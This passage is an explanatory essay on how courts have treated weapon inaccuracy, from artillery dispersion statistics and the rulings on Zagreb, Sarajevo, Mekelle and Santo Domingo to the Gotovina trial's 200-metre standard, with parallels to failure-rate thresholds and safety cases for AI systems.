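# Numerical error limits in court: the Gotovina 200-metre standard and failure-rate thresholds for AI

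## Background: how weapons miss, what the law asks, and what a failure-rate threshold is

A numerical error limit sets how far, or how often, a weapon or machine may go wrong before someone treats it as unlawful or unsafe. In 2011 trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, relying heavily on their own standard that shells landing more than 200 metres from a military target were evidence of an unlawful attack. In November 2012 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber rejected that standard and acquitted him, observing that the trial judges never explained how they arrived at 200 metres. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints the key passages in its casebook entry *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*. Some misses are still more suspicious than others, since a shell that lands five kilometres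 from the nearest barracks needs explaining in a way that one landing 20 metres away does not. The difficulty is justifying a particular figure as the dividing line, and regulators and AI developers face it too whenever they set a tolerable failure rate.

### Why unguided shells miss

If a crew fires several shells of the same type from the same gun with identical settings, the shells land in a scattered pattern, which gunners call dispersion. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) attributes dispersion to small differences between rounds in the speed at which the shell leaves the barrel, the angle of the barrel, and the wind during flight. Even a skilled crew cannot correct for these differences, because they are beyond its control or impractical to measure.

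The usual measure of dispersion is the probable error, the distance along one axis from the average point of impact within which half of all shots fall. If a gun has a probable error of 50 metres in range, half of its shells land within 50 metres long or short of that point. The manual gives the share of shells within wider bands as 82 per cent for two probable errors (here 100 metres), 96 per cent for three and 100 per cent for four. The scatter roughly follows the normal, bell-shaped curve, on which a probable error equals 0.6745 of a standard deviation, so this gun's standard deviation is about 74 metres. The manual's 100 per cent is rounded up, because on that curve about seven shells in a thousand land more than four probable errors out even when nothing has gone wrong.

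A systematic error moves the whole group. If the crew has a wrong wind estimate or wrong target coordinates, every shell is affected in the same way, and firing more shells does not average the error out. Armament Research Services, a technical consultancy, explained in a 2017 report on indirect fire for the ICRC that crews can largely remove such errors when they see where their shells land and adjust. Without that feedback, they depend on forecasts and measurements. Beyond about 15 kilometres, errors from the weather, especially wind, tend to dominate, and data from four hours earlier may no longer describe the air that the shell flies through. The terms can be confusing, because the American manual calls shared errors "constant" and random ones "systemic".

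An error shared by every shell can greatly increase the number of craters far from the target. Normally, about 4 in 100 shells from the 50-metre gun land more than 150 metres long or short. If a wrong wind estimate makes every shell travel 100 metres too far, that rises to about 25 in 100, nearly all of them long.

*On the Misuse of Field Artillery Firing Tables* (Lebegern, 1973) quantifies both kinds of error for a 155-millimetre howitzer whose fire an observer corrects. Lebegern worked at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories and was evidently frustrated that people misread the tables. The figures below are probable errors in range, in metres.

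| Distance to target | 2,000 metres | 6,000 metres | 10,000 metres | 14,000 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter around the group's centre | 10 | 19 | 29 | 42 |
| Error of the centre itself | 43 | 47 | 51 | 57 |
| Both combined | 44 | 51 | 59 | 71 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two errors, so at 6,000 metres it is √(19² + 47²), or about 51. At every distance, the placement of the group contributes more to the total than the scatter within it. Gunners' firing tables list only the scatter, and Lebegern complained that people quoted it as the weapon's accuracy.

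Another common measure, the circular error probable, is the radius of a circle around the average point of impact that holds half the shots. It is larger than the probable error for the same gun (about 1.75 times if the pattern is circular) because it counts misses in every direction. The report for the ICRC gives 95 metres for 155-millimetre guns at 15 kilometres and 275 metres at 30. For an unguided 122-millimetre rocket with a maximum range of 20 kilometres, it estimates a total error of 160 metres across the line of fire and 300 metres along it. A shot's distance from the target is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the weapon and the range.

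### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its central treaty text on attacks is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Whether a bridge qualifies can therefore change from week to week.

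Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were a single target is also indiscriminate. The ICRC's *Rule 12*, part of its study of customary law, concludes that state practice has made the basic definition binding in both international and non-international conflicts.

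So whether an attack is indiscriminate depends heavily on where the attacker aimed. If a crew aims at a barracks with a gun that can hit it, a shell that lands 300 metres wide does not by itself make the attack indiscriminate. A crew that fires at the town in general is still attacking indiscriminately, even if a shell happens to hit the barracks. Judges can rarely observe the aim directly. They may have orders and witnesses, but otherwise they have to infer the aim from the craters, whose positions also depend on dispersion and systematic error.

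Two further rules concern what an attacker should have foreseen. The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander who knows how widely the guns scatter must take that into account before firing. Under the duty to take precautions, in Article 57, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. A commander who chooses an inaccurate rocket launcher when an accurate gun is available may have breached this duty, even if every rocket was aimed at a lawful target.

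None of these rules contains a distance or a percentage. The deciding words are "specific", "feasible" and "excessive". *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study of autonomous weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports an argument from a workshop of legal experts that some of the rules require contextual judgements that nobody can translate into technical indicators. This is a good argument against replacing the rules with a number, but a weaker one against using numbers to apply them, because a gun's measured scatter affects whether a crew could direct it at one building in a crowded street.

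### Rule, presumption or evidence

In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. When judges infer something they cannot observe, such as where a crew aimed, the inference must be the only reasonable one the evidence allows. If the evidence also reasonably allows an innocent explanation, the judges must acquit. Courts do not usually attach a percentage to this standard.

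A number can have three legal roles, and the support it needs depends on the role. Suppose a shell lands 300 metres from the nearest military target and the limit is 200 metres.

If the limit is a rule of law, whoever fires a shell that lands beyond it has broken the law, and the prosecution needs to prove nothing more about aim. Speed limits work the same way, since a driver who exceeds one commits an offence even on an empty road. A lawmaker with the authority to do so must set such a limit, and the number can be somewhat arbitrary. A legislature may choose 50 kilometres an hour without proving that 51 is dangerous.

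Used as an evidential presumption, the same limit makes the 300-metre miss proof of a separate fact, that the crew was not aiming at the target, unless someone shows otherwise. The Protocol also contains presumptions, but without numbers. In case of doubt, Article 50 presumes that a person is a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that a house or school is not in military use. States agreed on these presumptions to protect civilians when soldiers are unsure. A presumption that judges devise for a particular trial has no such agreement behind it. It is justified only as far as the distance of a miss indicates where the crew was aiming, and it risks shifting the burden of proof onto the accused.

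In the Gotovina appeal, both sides described the 200-metre standard as a presumption, but they disagreed about which side it favoured. In the passages the ICRC reprints, the defence objects to a presumption that shells landing outside the radius were unlawful. The prosecution answers that the presumption worked against its case and was "generous and favourable to Gotovina", because the trial judges had treated shells landing inside the radius as aimed at a lawful target.

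A number's most modest role is as one piece of evidence. An artillery expert might testify that this gun, at that distance and in that weather, puts nearly all its shells within 200 metres of the aim point. The judges would weigh the stray shell together with the orders, the positions of the observers and the chance that a military truck was passing. The expert's figure has to come from measurements that fit the case. If they fit poorly, the judges can give the figure less weight without rejecting the other evidence.

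### Acceptable failure rates and safety cases

Engineers and regulators face a related problem when they decide whether a system is safe enough to use. An acceptance criterion is the stated condition a system must meet before it is used, and it need not be a number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This principle is much closer in spirit to the feasible precautions of Article 57 than to a count of failures.

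A numerical criterion is often an acceptable failure rate, the highest frequency of a defined failure that a rule or a developer will allow. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, treats setting this rate as a value judgment. It compares the rate to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which came out of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. Tests can show whether a system meets such a rate, but not whether the rate was the right one to choose.

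A test yields only an estimate of a system's true failure rate. Suppose the acceptable rate is 0.5 per cent, and a developer runs a system 1,000 times and counts two failures. The measured rate is 0.2 per cent, but a system with a true failure rate of 0.63 per cent would still produce two failures or fewer in about one such series out of 20. This makes 0.63 per cent the upper confidence bound at 95 per cent confidence, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results. *Bounding the Black Box* would certify a system only if this bound does not exceed the acceptable rate, so the system fails. If the developer runs 10,000 tests and counts 20 failures, the measured rate is the same, but the bound falls to about 0.29 per cent and the system passes. Very rare failures, such as deaths on the road, require an enormous amount of testing.

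Missing information helps the accused in a criminal court, but it counts against an AI developer who must show that a confidence bound on the failure rate is below a threshold, because the bound stays high until enough testing brings it down. A figure too uncertain to convict a general might therefore be enough to keep a machine out of service.

Figures of this kind usually form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for the most capable AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) breaks a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links them. A failure rate is part of the evidence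 and is seldom enough alone. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that the lack of crashes in testing is only part of the argument.

The "stated conditions" in that definition matter because a measured rate holds only for the conditions under which it was measured, its operating conditions. The scatter figures in Lebegern's firing tables came from proving grounds, where professional gunners fired individually weighed shells, kept the propellant at a constant temperature, and did not fire when the wind was too strong. The Army used those figures to set a pass mark for its trainees, which required a unit to place its rounds inside a box eight probable errors long, or 152 metres at a range of 6,000 metres. Lebegern calculated that the box should have been 408 metres long, because units attacking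 a real target also misplace the centre of the group. Although the 152-metre figure was a sound measure of proving-ground scatter, it was a bad pass mark for crews in the field, because on the normal curve about three in ten rounds from a competent crew would fall beyond the ends of the box.

Software testers can make the same mistake. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calculates how many randomly chosen test cases are needed to show that a failure probability is below a set limit, and notes that a developer's existing test cases often do not follow the required distribution of conditions. If a developer tests a driving system only in daylight but sells it for use at night, the mismatch acts like a wrong wind estimate, and ten times as many daylight tests only give a tighter bound on the failure probability in daylight. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops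 statistical certificates for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and says their main risk is that people will read them as unconditional claims of safety. The certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and the certified result can change substantially when those assumptions change.

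## Four rulings on inaccurate weapons that set no distance limit

Between 2004 and 2012, three international bodies issued four rulings on attacks in which a weapon scattered too widely for its surroundings or bombs fell kilometres from a lawful target. Two of the rulings came from the ICTY, the Yugoslavia tribunal that tried Gotovina. All four went against the attacker, but none set a maximum distance by which a shot may miss. The Zagreb judgment contains the fullest reasoning.

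### Zagreb, May 1995

Milan Martić was president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb state inside Croatia. On 1 May 1995 the Croatian army attacked Western Slavonia, one of the breakaway state's regions, and took it within days. On the first day Martić's chief of staff, General Milan Čeleketić, ordered his army's Orkan rocket unit to a position about 50 kilometres south of Zagreb. Rockets hit central Zagreb without warning the next morning, and again around midday on 3 May. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), the trial judges found that the two attacks killed seven people and injured 214. The rockets struck a school, the Croatian National Theatre and a children's hospital, among other places.

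The M-87 Orkan is an unguided rocket meant mainly for use against soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each rocket fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, each bomblet held 420 pellets, and a pellet can kill at up to ten metres. The rocket opens 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground and releases the bomblets, which fall over about two hectares (roughly three football pitches) and explode on impact.

The bigger problem was the error in where the rocket would open. The judges relied largely on Jožef Poje, a lieutenant colonel who wrote an expert report on the attack. They found that this error grows with range and reaches about 1,000 metres in any direction at the maximum range of 50 kilometres. For a launch from 49 kilometres, Poje gave an ellipse of 972 by 1,032 metres and said that some bomblets could fall about 100 metres outside it. The launcher had stood between 47 and 51 kilometres from Zagreb,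 close to that maximum range.

The defence argued that the city contained lawful targets. Martić's army had reported to Belgrade on 2 May that it had fired at three of them: the Defence Ministry, the Presidential Palace and Plešo airport. The judges compared this list with the damage and found that, of the three, the rockets had hit only the airport, where a single bomblet landed in a car park. The army's report also mentioned a hit on the Defence Ministry in Križanićeva Street, but the ministry is in a different street nearby, and the building the rockets struck in Križanićeva Street was the school.

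The judges held that it was irrelevant whether Zagreb contained military targets, because the Orkan, fired from that distance, was "incapable of hitting specific targets". They therefore didn't need to measure how far each impact was from the nearest of these targets, or to set a distance limit. They objected to firing this weapon into a city from so far away, wherever the bomblets landed.

The evidence allows a rough check of the word "incapable". A witness put the Defence Ministry complex at 300 by 400 metres. Suppose that the crew aims perfectly at its centre and that Poje's ellipse marks the gunners' usual outer limit of four probable errors. If 972 and 1,032 metres are the full width and length of the ellipse, about 42 rockets in 100 would open above the complex. If they are distances from its centre, which fits better with an error of "about 1,000m in any direction", the figure is about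 13. A wrong wind estimate would lower both figures. So a rocket could hit the ministry, but most rockets aimed at it would release their bomblets over the surrounding streets. A crew therefore could not direct the weapon at the ministry in the sense of Article 51, which is probably what the judges meant by "incapable".

The judges tied this finding to "the firing range in this specific instance", but they also called the Orkan "an indiscriminate weapon" without mentioning range. The narrower finding, limited to that range, has better support. The error shrinks at shorter ranges, and an officer from Martić's army testified that people familiar with such weapons knew they were meant for wide areas, not points. A wide scatter might not be a legal problem against an armoured column on an empty plain.

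The crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so the judges still had to establish Martić's state of mind. An earlier appeal ruling, on the siege of Sarajevo, allowed judges to infer a direct attack on civilians from a weapon's indiscriminate character. They had to decide case by case, and could also consider the method of attack, the number and status of the victims, and how far the attacker had tried to take precautions. For the attack on Zagreb, the judges gave particular weight to the nature of the Orkan and to Martić's knowledge of its effects. The news media had covered the first day's casualties extensively, so by the second day that knowledge was hard to deny.

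The judges also had plenty of evidence about the aim of the attacks besides ballistics. Martić had threatened to shell Zagreb in a meeting with the American ambassador in October 1994, and said on the radio after the attacks that he had given the order. Čeleketić had told a newspaper in March 1995 that the enemy's weak points were "city squares and we know who goes there – civilians". The judges concluded that Martić meant to shell the city to retaliate against Croatia and deter further attacks. Without the two men's statements, the rockets would have been weaker support for an inference about aim, so the case is an imperfect precedent for inferring aim from inaccuracy alone.

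On appeal, according to the ICTY's appeal judgment (2008), Martić argued that the Orkan is precise even from a long distance, that the targets were large, that many armies had used similar weapons, and that the prosecution's experts lacked experience with the Orkan and relied on outdated material. He also argued that the shelling was a lawful reprisal or an act of self-defence. SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, reported that the Appeals Chamber rejected nine of his ten grounds of appeal, including those on Zagreb. The chamber upheld his 35-year sentence, which also covered many crimes elsewhere in Croatia, according to the ICTY press release *Appeals Chamber Affirms 35-Year Sentence for Milan Martić* (2008).

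A person who orders an attack is guilty if aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will result. In one of his rejected grounds of appeal, Martić complained that the trial judges had not specified how high that likelihood must be. The appeals judges answered that knowledge of just any risk, however low, is not enough, and otherwise found nothing wrong with the wording. The tribunal therefore convicted Martić without setting a number for either the permissible error or the necessary probability of harm.

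### Sarajevo: bombs that nobody could predict

Dragomir Milošević, no relation to Serbian president Slobodan Milošević, took command of the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo in August 1994. The corps used modified air bombs, which were aircraft bombs fitted with rocket motors and fired from a launcher on the ground. In December 2007, the trial judges called the modified air bomb "a highly inaccurate weapon with great explosive power", according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting's court report *Sarajevo Siege General Gets 33 Years*. They found that crews could only direct it at a general area, that nobody could predict where it would strike, and that the corps knew this well.

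This finding contains no distance, and it concerns unpredictable error, which is slightly different from the Orkan's wide scatter. Poje could draw an ellipse for the Orkan, so a commander could in principle work out when the rocket was safe to use. A commander cannot do that for a weapon whose error is unpredictable. A limit in metres would have been of little use here, because nobody could have shown before a launch that the bomb was likely to stay within it.

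Years later, at the trial of the Bosnian Serb army's commander, Ratko Mladić, the two sides still disagreed about how accurate the bombs were. Detektor's *Modified air bombs launched by Bosnian Serb Army were precise* (2015) reports that Mladić's expert called them precise, while the prosecutor said that they sometimes fell as far as 250 metres from their targets. Even an error of that size would hardly be enough on its own to condemn the weapon, since half the shells from an ordinary 155-millimetre gun miss by more than that at 30 kilometres. The bombs were worse mainly because of their destructive power and where the corps used them. A large bomb that misses by 250 metres can destroy a block of flats in a besieged city, but can hit nothing in open country.

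The defence, which did not rely mainly on accuracy, argued that Sarajevo was a theatre of heavy fighting and so could not count as a civilian area. The judges rejected this argument. They also had an order that Milošević issued on 6 April 1995, telling a brigade to prepare an air bomb, an imprecise and very destructive weapon, and choose a target "where the greatest casualties and material damage would be inflicted". As in Zagreb, the judges therefore did not have to infer his aim from inaccuracy alone.

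The legal findings were also broad. The ICTY's English case summary describes the shelling of civilian areas as "deliberate, indiscriminate, and/or excessive and disproportionate". An attack can be excessive even if the crew had a lawful target, so the judges could convict without deciding how near a military position each bomb had landed. IWPR's *Siege Sarajevo Conviction Upheld* reports that the appeals judges confirmed Milošević's guilt for ordering the air bomb attacks in November 2009. Another version of the ICTY summary, *Dragomir Milošević*, gives his final sentence as 29 years.

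### Mekelle, June 1998: two bombing runs on the same neighbourhood

The ruling on Mekelle, a town in northern Ethiopia, came from a commission of five arbitrators that Eritrea and Ethiopia set up after their 1998 to 2000 border war to decide each side's claims for compensation. Because the defendant was a state, nobody could go to prison, and the commission required "clear and convincing evidence" rather than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

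On 5 June 1998 Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to attack targets at and around Mekelle's airport. The airport was a lawful target because Ethiopia's combat aircraft operated from it. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2004) reconstructs the attacks as follows.

| Time | Target according to Eritrea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.45 p.m. | Airport | The aircraft strafed the airport |
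| About 3.30 p.m. | Airport | Cluster bombs fell on or near the runway |
| About 5 p.m. | Anti-aircraft defences north-west of the airfield | Cluster bombs fell on the Ayder neighbourhood and its school |
| About 6 p.m. | Airport | At least one cluster bomb fell on Ayder |

Ayder is about seven kilometres from the airport, on the opposite side of town, and by Eritrea's account at least four kilometres from the anti-aircraft defences. Ethiopia said 53 civilians were killed, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 people were wounded. Eritrea admitted only the 5 p.m. bombing, but the commission concluded that there had been two, based on witnesses, video, hospital records and a news agency report written that day.

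Ethiopia then argued that the odds against two crews making the same huge mistake were so long that Eritrea must have meant to bomb Ayder. The commission acknowledged the long odds but declined to draw that conclusion. Eritrea had obvious reasons to use its few aircraft against the airport and nothing to gain from starting a contest in bombing civilians, which Ethiopia's stronger air force would probably win. The same mistake could also have happened twice by accident if the ground crew loaded the same wrong coordinates into both aiming computers, or if the later pilot aimed at the smoke from the earlier attack.

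These explanations weaken the statistical argument because they make the two misses dependent. Suppose that one bombing run in 100 would hit Ayder by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that two runs in a row both hit it is one in 10,000. If both computers hold the same wrong coordinates, the second miss more or less follows from the first, and the chance is close to one in 100. This is again systematic error, which can make accidental strikes look deliberate.

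Eritrea was still liable because it had not taken all the feasible precautions that Article 57 requires. The commission accepted the choice of target and, perhaps surprisingly, the choice of cluster bombs. It also accepted that Eritrea had to use inexperienced pilots, since it had very few others and the law does not require the impossible. But two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, which the commission said "clearly indicates a lack of essential care".

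Two misses in three runs are weak statistical evidence. A crew whose runs went wrong only 13.5 per cent of the time would still miss at least twice in three runs about one time in 20, even if the misses were independent. The commission had other grounds, however. After early news reports of the bombing, the deputy commander of the air force questioned only one of the two pilots and had neither aircraft inspected. The commission received no evidence of any later change in training. Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots or provide evidence from them. Because Eritrea held all the information that might have explained the misses, the commission drew an adverse inference, meaning that it counted the missing evidence against Eritrea.

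Any sensible distance limit would have given the same answer for misses of four and seven kilometres, but it would not have shown whether Eritrea had been careless, unlucky or malicious. The commission also would not presume anything from shellfire whose purpose it could not establish. In the same award, it dismissed Ethiopia's claims of indiscriminate shelling in the border district of Irob because the evidence did not connect the shells well enough with the military operations under way.

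### Santo Domingo, December 1998

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued the last of the four rulings, *Case of the Santo Domingo Massacre v. Colombia*, on 30 November 2012, two weeks after Gotovina's acquittal. The case concerned an attack during an airborne military operation near a small village. According to the court's summary, the crew of a Colombian air force helicopter dropped a cluster device, an adapter holding six fragmentation bombs, on the main street at 10.02 a.m. on 13 December 1998. The bombs killed 17 civilians, six of them children, and wounded 27.

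The court held that because of the device's lethal power and limited precision, dropping it on or near the village violated the duty of precaution. Under this ruling, the exact aim point does not matter. The crew either bombed civilians by aiming at the street or aimed at something close by with a weapon that could still hit the houses. A limit in metres would have added little, since the village was within reach of the device's error and fragments in both cases.

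The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought the case to the court, considered that the crew knew the people below were civilians. A finding on precautions is milder because it faults Colombia for using an unsuitable weapon and does not require proof of what the crew knew or intended.

### Error, setting and choice of weapon

The size of the miss does not explain these outcomes. The largest misses, at Mekelle, led only to a finding of carelessness, although the commission used a lower standard of proof than a criminal court and considered the charge of deliberate bombing at length. In Zagreb, a smaller error of about one kilometre helped to prove an intentional attack on civilians. The cases differed because the Zagreb error was inherent in the weapon and known before anyone fired, while the misses at Mekelle were mishaps that nobody could explain.

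In the Zagreb, Sarajevo and Santo Domingo cases, the judges asked how accurately the weapon could be expected to perform, what stood around the target, and whether a responsible commander would have chosen that weapon there. The Gotovina trial judges instead used the 200 Metre Standard to infer where a crew had aimed from where its shell landed. Both methods use error figures, but in the first method the figure comes from the weapon itself and changes with range. The first method also leaves room for other evidence. A Case Matrix Network digest for practitioners lists a weapon that is hard to guide accurately as one possible sign of intent to target civilians, along with others such as a ceasefire or the absence of military objects nearby.

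Inaccuracy is also only one of the things that make a weapon dangerous in a town. *Unacceptable Risk* (Brehm, 2014), a study of explosive weapons for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists three sources of wide-area effects: a large blast or fragmentation radius, the firing of many munitions at once, and inaccurate delivery. The Orkan combined all three. Three of the four rulings concerned weapons that scatter smaller munitions and so cover a wide area even when a shot lands exactly on target. States have since restricted this type of weapon by treaty.

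The rulings are open to the objection that they give commanders no clear limit. A battery commander who knows that the guns have a probable error of 60 metres, and that the nearest flats are 150 metres from the target, cannot learn from these rulings whether to fire. Criminal law is supposed to avoid that kind of uncertainty. The Martić judgment quotes, on another point, the principle that "norms of criminal law must always provide individuals with sufficient notice". Brehm also wants a clear boundary, but she defines it by the kind of weapon and the kind of place, not by distance. She asks states to commit themselves to preventing the use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated areas.

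The rulings imply an answer, though the judges never stated it. A commander knows, or can find out, how widely the available weapons scatter at the planned range, how large the target is and what surrounds it. If most shots would probably fall among homes, the commander has to move closer, use something more accurate or hold fire. After a serious miss, the commander has to find out what went wrong before sending the next crew. An officer can apply this guidance before an attack, when it is most useful. What it requires depends on the circumstances. Eritrea did not have to find experienced pilots it lacked, but it could have inspected its bombing computers.

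The requirement of intent also somewhat weakens the complaint. Under the standard that the appeals judges confirmed in Martić's case, a commander who accepts a small risk and is unlucky has not committed a crime. The state may still have to pay compensation for poor precautions, and the law is most uncertain there, but this is the mildest penalty and less alarming for the officer.

This works well for a rocket with a one-kilometre error fired into the middle of a capital. It is less convincing for the battery commander whose target is 150 metres from flats, where competent officers using the same firing tables might disagree. None of the four rulings had to settle a case in which ordinary artillery fired at real military targets in a town and most shells landed within a few hundred metres of them.

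## The Gotovina trial: how 200 metres became the test

The judges in the Gotovina trial had to decide whether gun crews had aimed at military targets inside four towns or at the towns themselves.

The shelling opened Operation Storm, the Croatian army's campaign to retake the Krajina region from Martić's breakaway Serb state. Most of the operation took place between 4 and 7 August 1995, according to the ICTY's appeal judgment, *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Mladen Markač* (2012). Gotovina commanded the southern part of the operation, and Mladen Markač, an assistant interior minister, commanded the Special Police. On 4 and 5 August, Croatian forces shelled Knin, the breakaway state's capital, and the smaller towns of Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac. Prosecutors charged Gotovina, Markač and Ivan Čermak with taking part in a plan to remove the Serbs from the region permanently, partly by shelling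 civilian areas.

The trial lasted 303 days, and the judges heard 145 witnesses and admitted 4,819 exhibits, according to an ICTY press release. But they lacked many of the artillery documents that might have shown where the gunners were aiming. The ICTY's *Judgement Summary for Gotovina et al* (2011) describes a long dispute with Croatia over these documents, some of which surfaced gradually while others never arrived. In July 2010 the judges declined to order Croatia to produce the missing documents, while accepting that questions about them remained open.

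### An order with two readings

On 2 August Gotovina ordered the artillery to put Knin and several other towns "under artillery fire". In *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina, Ivan Čermak, Mladen Markač* (2011), the ICTY trial judges said that this order, taken at face value, meant crews should treat whole towns as targets. Gotovina's chief of artillery, Marko Rajčić, testified that it meant crews were to keep up disruptive fire on targets he had already selected inside the towns, each with its own coordinates.

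The surviving documents fitted both readings. Rajčić's older target lists gave numbers and coordinates for sites in Knin, and one artillery group reported firing at targets with matching numbers. But the same group also reported firing at least 24 shells at Knin, or its general area, without naming a target. A brigade described its rocket fire using circles on a map, each about 300 metres across, which would have been a very crude way to aim. The reports were incomplete and partly in code, so the judges couldn't tell whether the crews had aimed this imprecisely or had just left out details of their targets.

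The method of fire was also ambiguous. Crews had shelled Knin at intervals, and SENSE reported that the prosecution's expert, Harry Konings, and the defence's, Geoffrey Corn, agreed that such fire can be used either to disrupt an army or to harass civilians. The judges also found that the army's rocket launchers, as used in Knin, were not inherently indiscriminate. They therefore could not do what the judges in the Zagreb case had done and condemn the attack for the choice of weapon alone.

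The remaining evidence was the craters. Site by site, the judges compared where shells had landed with where the military targets stood, a method the Appeals Chamber later called the Impact Analysis. To do this, they needed to know how far a shell could land from its intended target.

### Three witnesses on accuracy

The judges relied on three witnesses for their error figures.

| Witness | Weapon | Error |
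|---|---|---|
| Konings | 155-millimetre gun at 14.5 kilometres | Up to 55 metres in range and 5 metres sideways from internal factors, and 18 to 60 metres for each external factor, such as wind or air temperature |
| Rajčić | 130-millimetre gun at 26 kilometres | About 70 to 75 metres in range and 15 metres "along the axis", with shells normally scattering over an area 35 metres across |
| Andrew Leslie, a prosecution witness | 130-millimetre guns and rocket launchers | A first shot within 400 metres of the target is "acceptable" |

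At Knin the army had fired 130-millimetre guns from 25 and 27 kilometres away, and BM-21 launchers, which fire unguided 122-millimetre rockets, from 18 to 20 kilometres. These weapons were 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres farther from the town than the gun in Konings's example was from its target. Konings and Rajčić both said that the BM-21 covers a broader area than the 130-millimetre gun. In the appeal passages that the ICRC reprints, neither said how much broader, so Leslie's 400 metres was the only estimate that covered the rockets.

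The three men were also describing different things. Konings separated the sources of error, some of which a crew can measure and correct for before firing. Rajčić gave figures for the gun as a whole. By "along the axis" he presumably meant sideways, since he gave the error in range separately. Leslie gave a rule of thumb for a first shot. When the judges weighed these figures, they did not say whether any was a probable error, which half of all shells exceed, or an outer limit, which hardly any exceed.

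The judges gave Leslie's figure little weight because he had not testified as an artillery expert or explained its basis in detail, so they could not tell which of Konings's factors it included. In paragraph 1898 they acknowledged that the variation was hard to determine and depended on factors "on which the Trial Chamber has not received detailed evidence". Three sentences later they adopted the 200 Metre Standard, considering it "a reasonable interpretation of the evidence" that any shell landing within 200 metres of an identified target had been deliberately fired at that target. They offered no calculation linking this distance to the witnesses' figures, and the omission became a central issue on appeal.

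As the judges worded it, the standard only helps the accused. The judges could give them the benefit of the doubt on every shell that landed within 200 metres of a target, without proof that 200 metres was exactly right. A shell that landed 250 metres away may still have been aimed at that target. To count it against the accused, the judges had to exclude error as a reasonable explanation, which required a well-founded outer limit on the error.

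### Inside and outside the radius

In Knin, shells had landed within 200 metres of the Serb army's headquarters, two barracks, the police station, the railway station and Martić's home. The judges treated all of these as lawful targets, or as places the Croatian army could in good faith have considered lawful. They also gave the army the benefit of the doubt on the post office, although the evidence about its role in Serb communications was inconsistent, and on a local factory, although they did not know whether it had begun its planned production of weapons-related goods.

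They took a very different view of shells that landed farther out. The distances below are from the nearest target that Rajčić identified.

| Site in Knin | Shells | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Building of the European Community's monitors | About 40 | About 300 metres |
| A house | At least 1 | About 300 metres |
| Area around a railway fuel store | At least 1 | About 350 metres |
| Hospital | At least 4 | About 450 metres |
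| Cemetery | At least 1 | About 700 metres |

At least three more shells landed in a field in front of the United Nations compound. The army's lists included a monastery about 200 metres from the edge of the field and a barracks across the road. Rajčić testified that the crews had not fired at either one, and no surviving report mentioned them, so the judges refused to treat these shells as near misses. The judges therefore classified shells based on testimony about targets as well as distance.

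Together these sites account for the "at least 50" shells that the judges counted as evidence against the army. The judges gave four reasons why error could not explain these shells. The sites were 300 to 700 metres from any target, the shells were numerous, the sites lay on the southern, eastern and northern outskirts, and the artillery group had reported firing at Knin in general. In the judges' words, "too many projectiles impacted in areas which were too far away". They also considered whether crews had fired at passing military vehicles. One shell had hit a police car east of the town, but the judges had little evidence of other vehicles near these sites, or of observers who could have seen them.

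About 40 of the 50 shells landed near one building, roughly 100 metres outside the 200-metre radius. The judges counted them as 40 misses, but if a single wrong setting or wind estimate sent them there, they were closer to one mistake. The shells that landed at the hospital and the cemetery are harder to explain by error, but the judges could place only about five there.

The army had fired at least 900 shells at Knin, about 600 on the first day and 300 on the second, so the 50 make up less than 6 per cent. The judges acknowledged that the number of civilian sites hit "may appear limited" beside this total. But they said that they had been able to locate only some of the impacts, that a considerable portion of those had hit civilian objects or areas, and that even a few shells can greatly affect civilians nearby. The last point is true, but the harm shells cause is not evidence of where the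 army aimed them.

The argument from located impacts also has a weakness. Much of the evidence on where shells fell came from international observers and Serb residents, who noticed the shells that landed near them. The court was more likely to hear about a crater outside the monitors' building than one behind the wall of an army barracks, so the proportion of civilian sites among the located impacts may not match the proportion among all 900.

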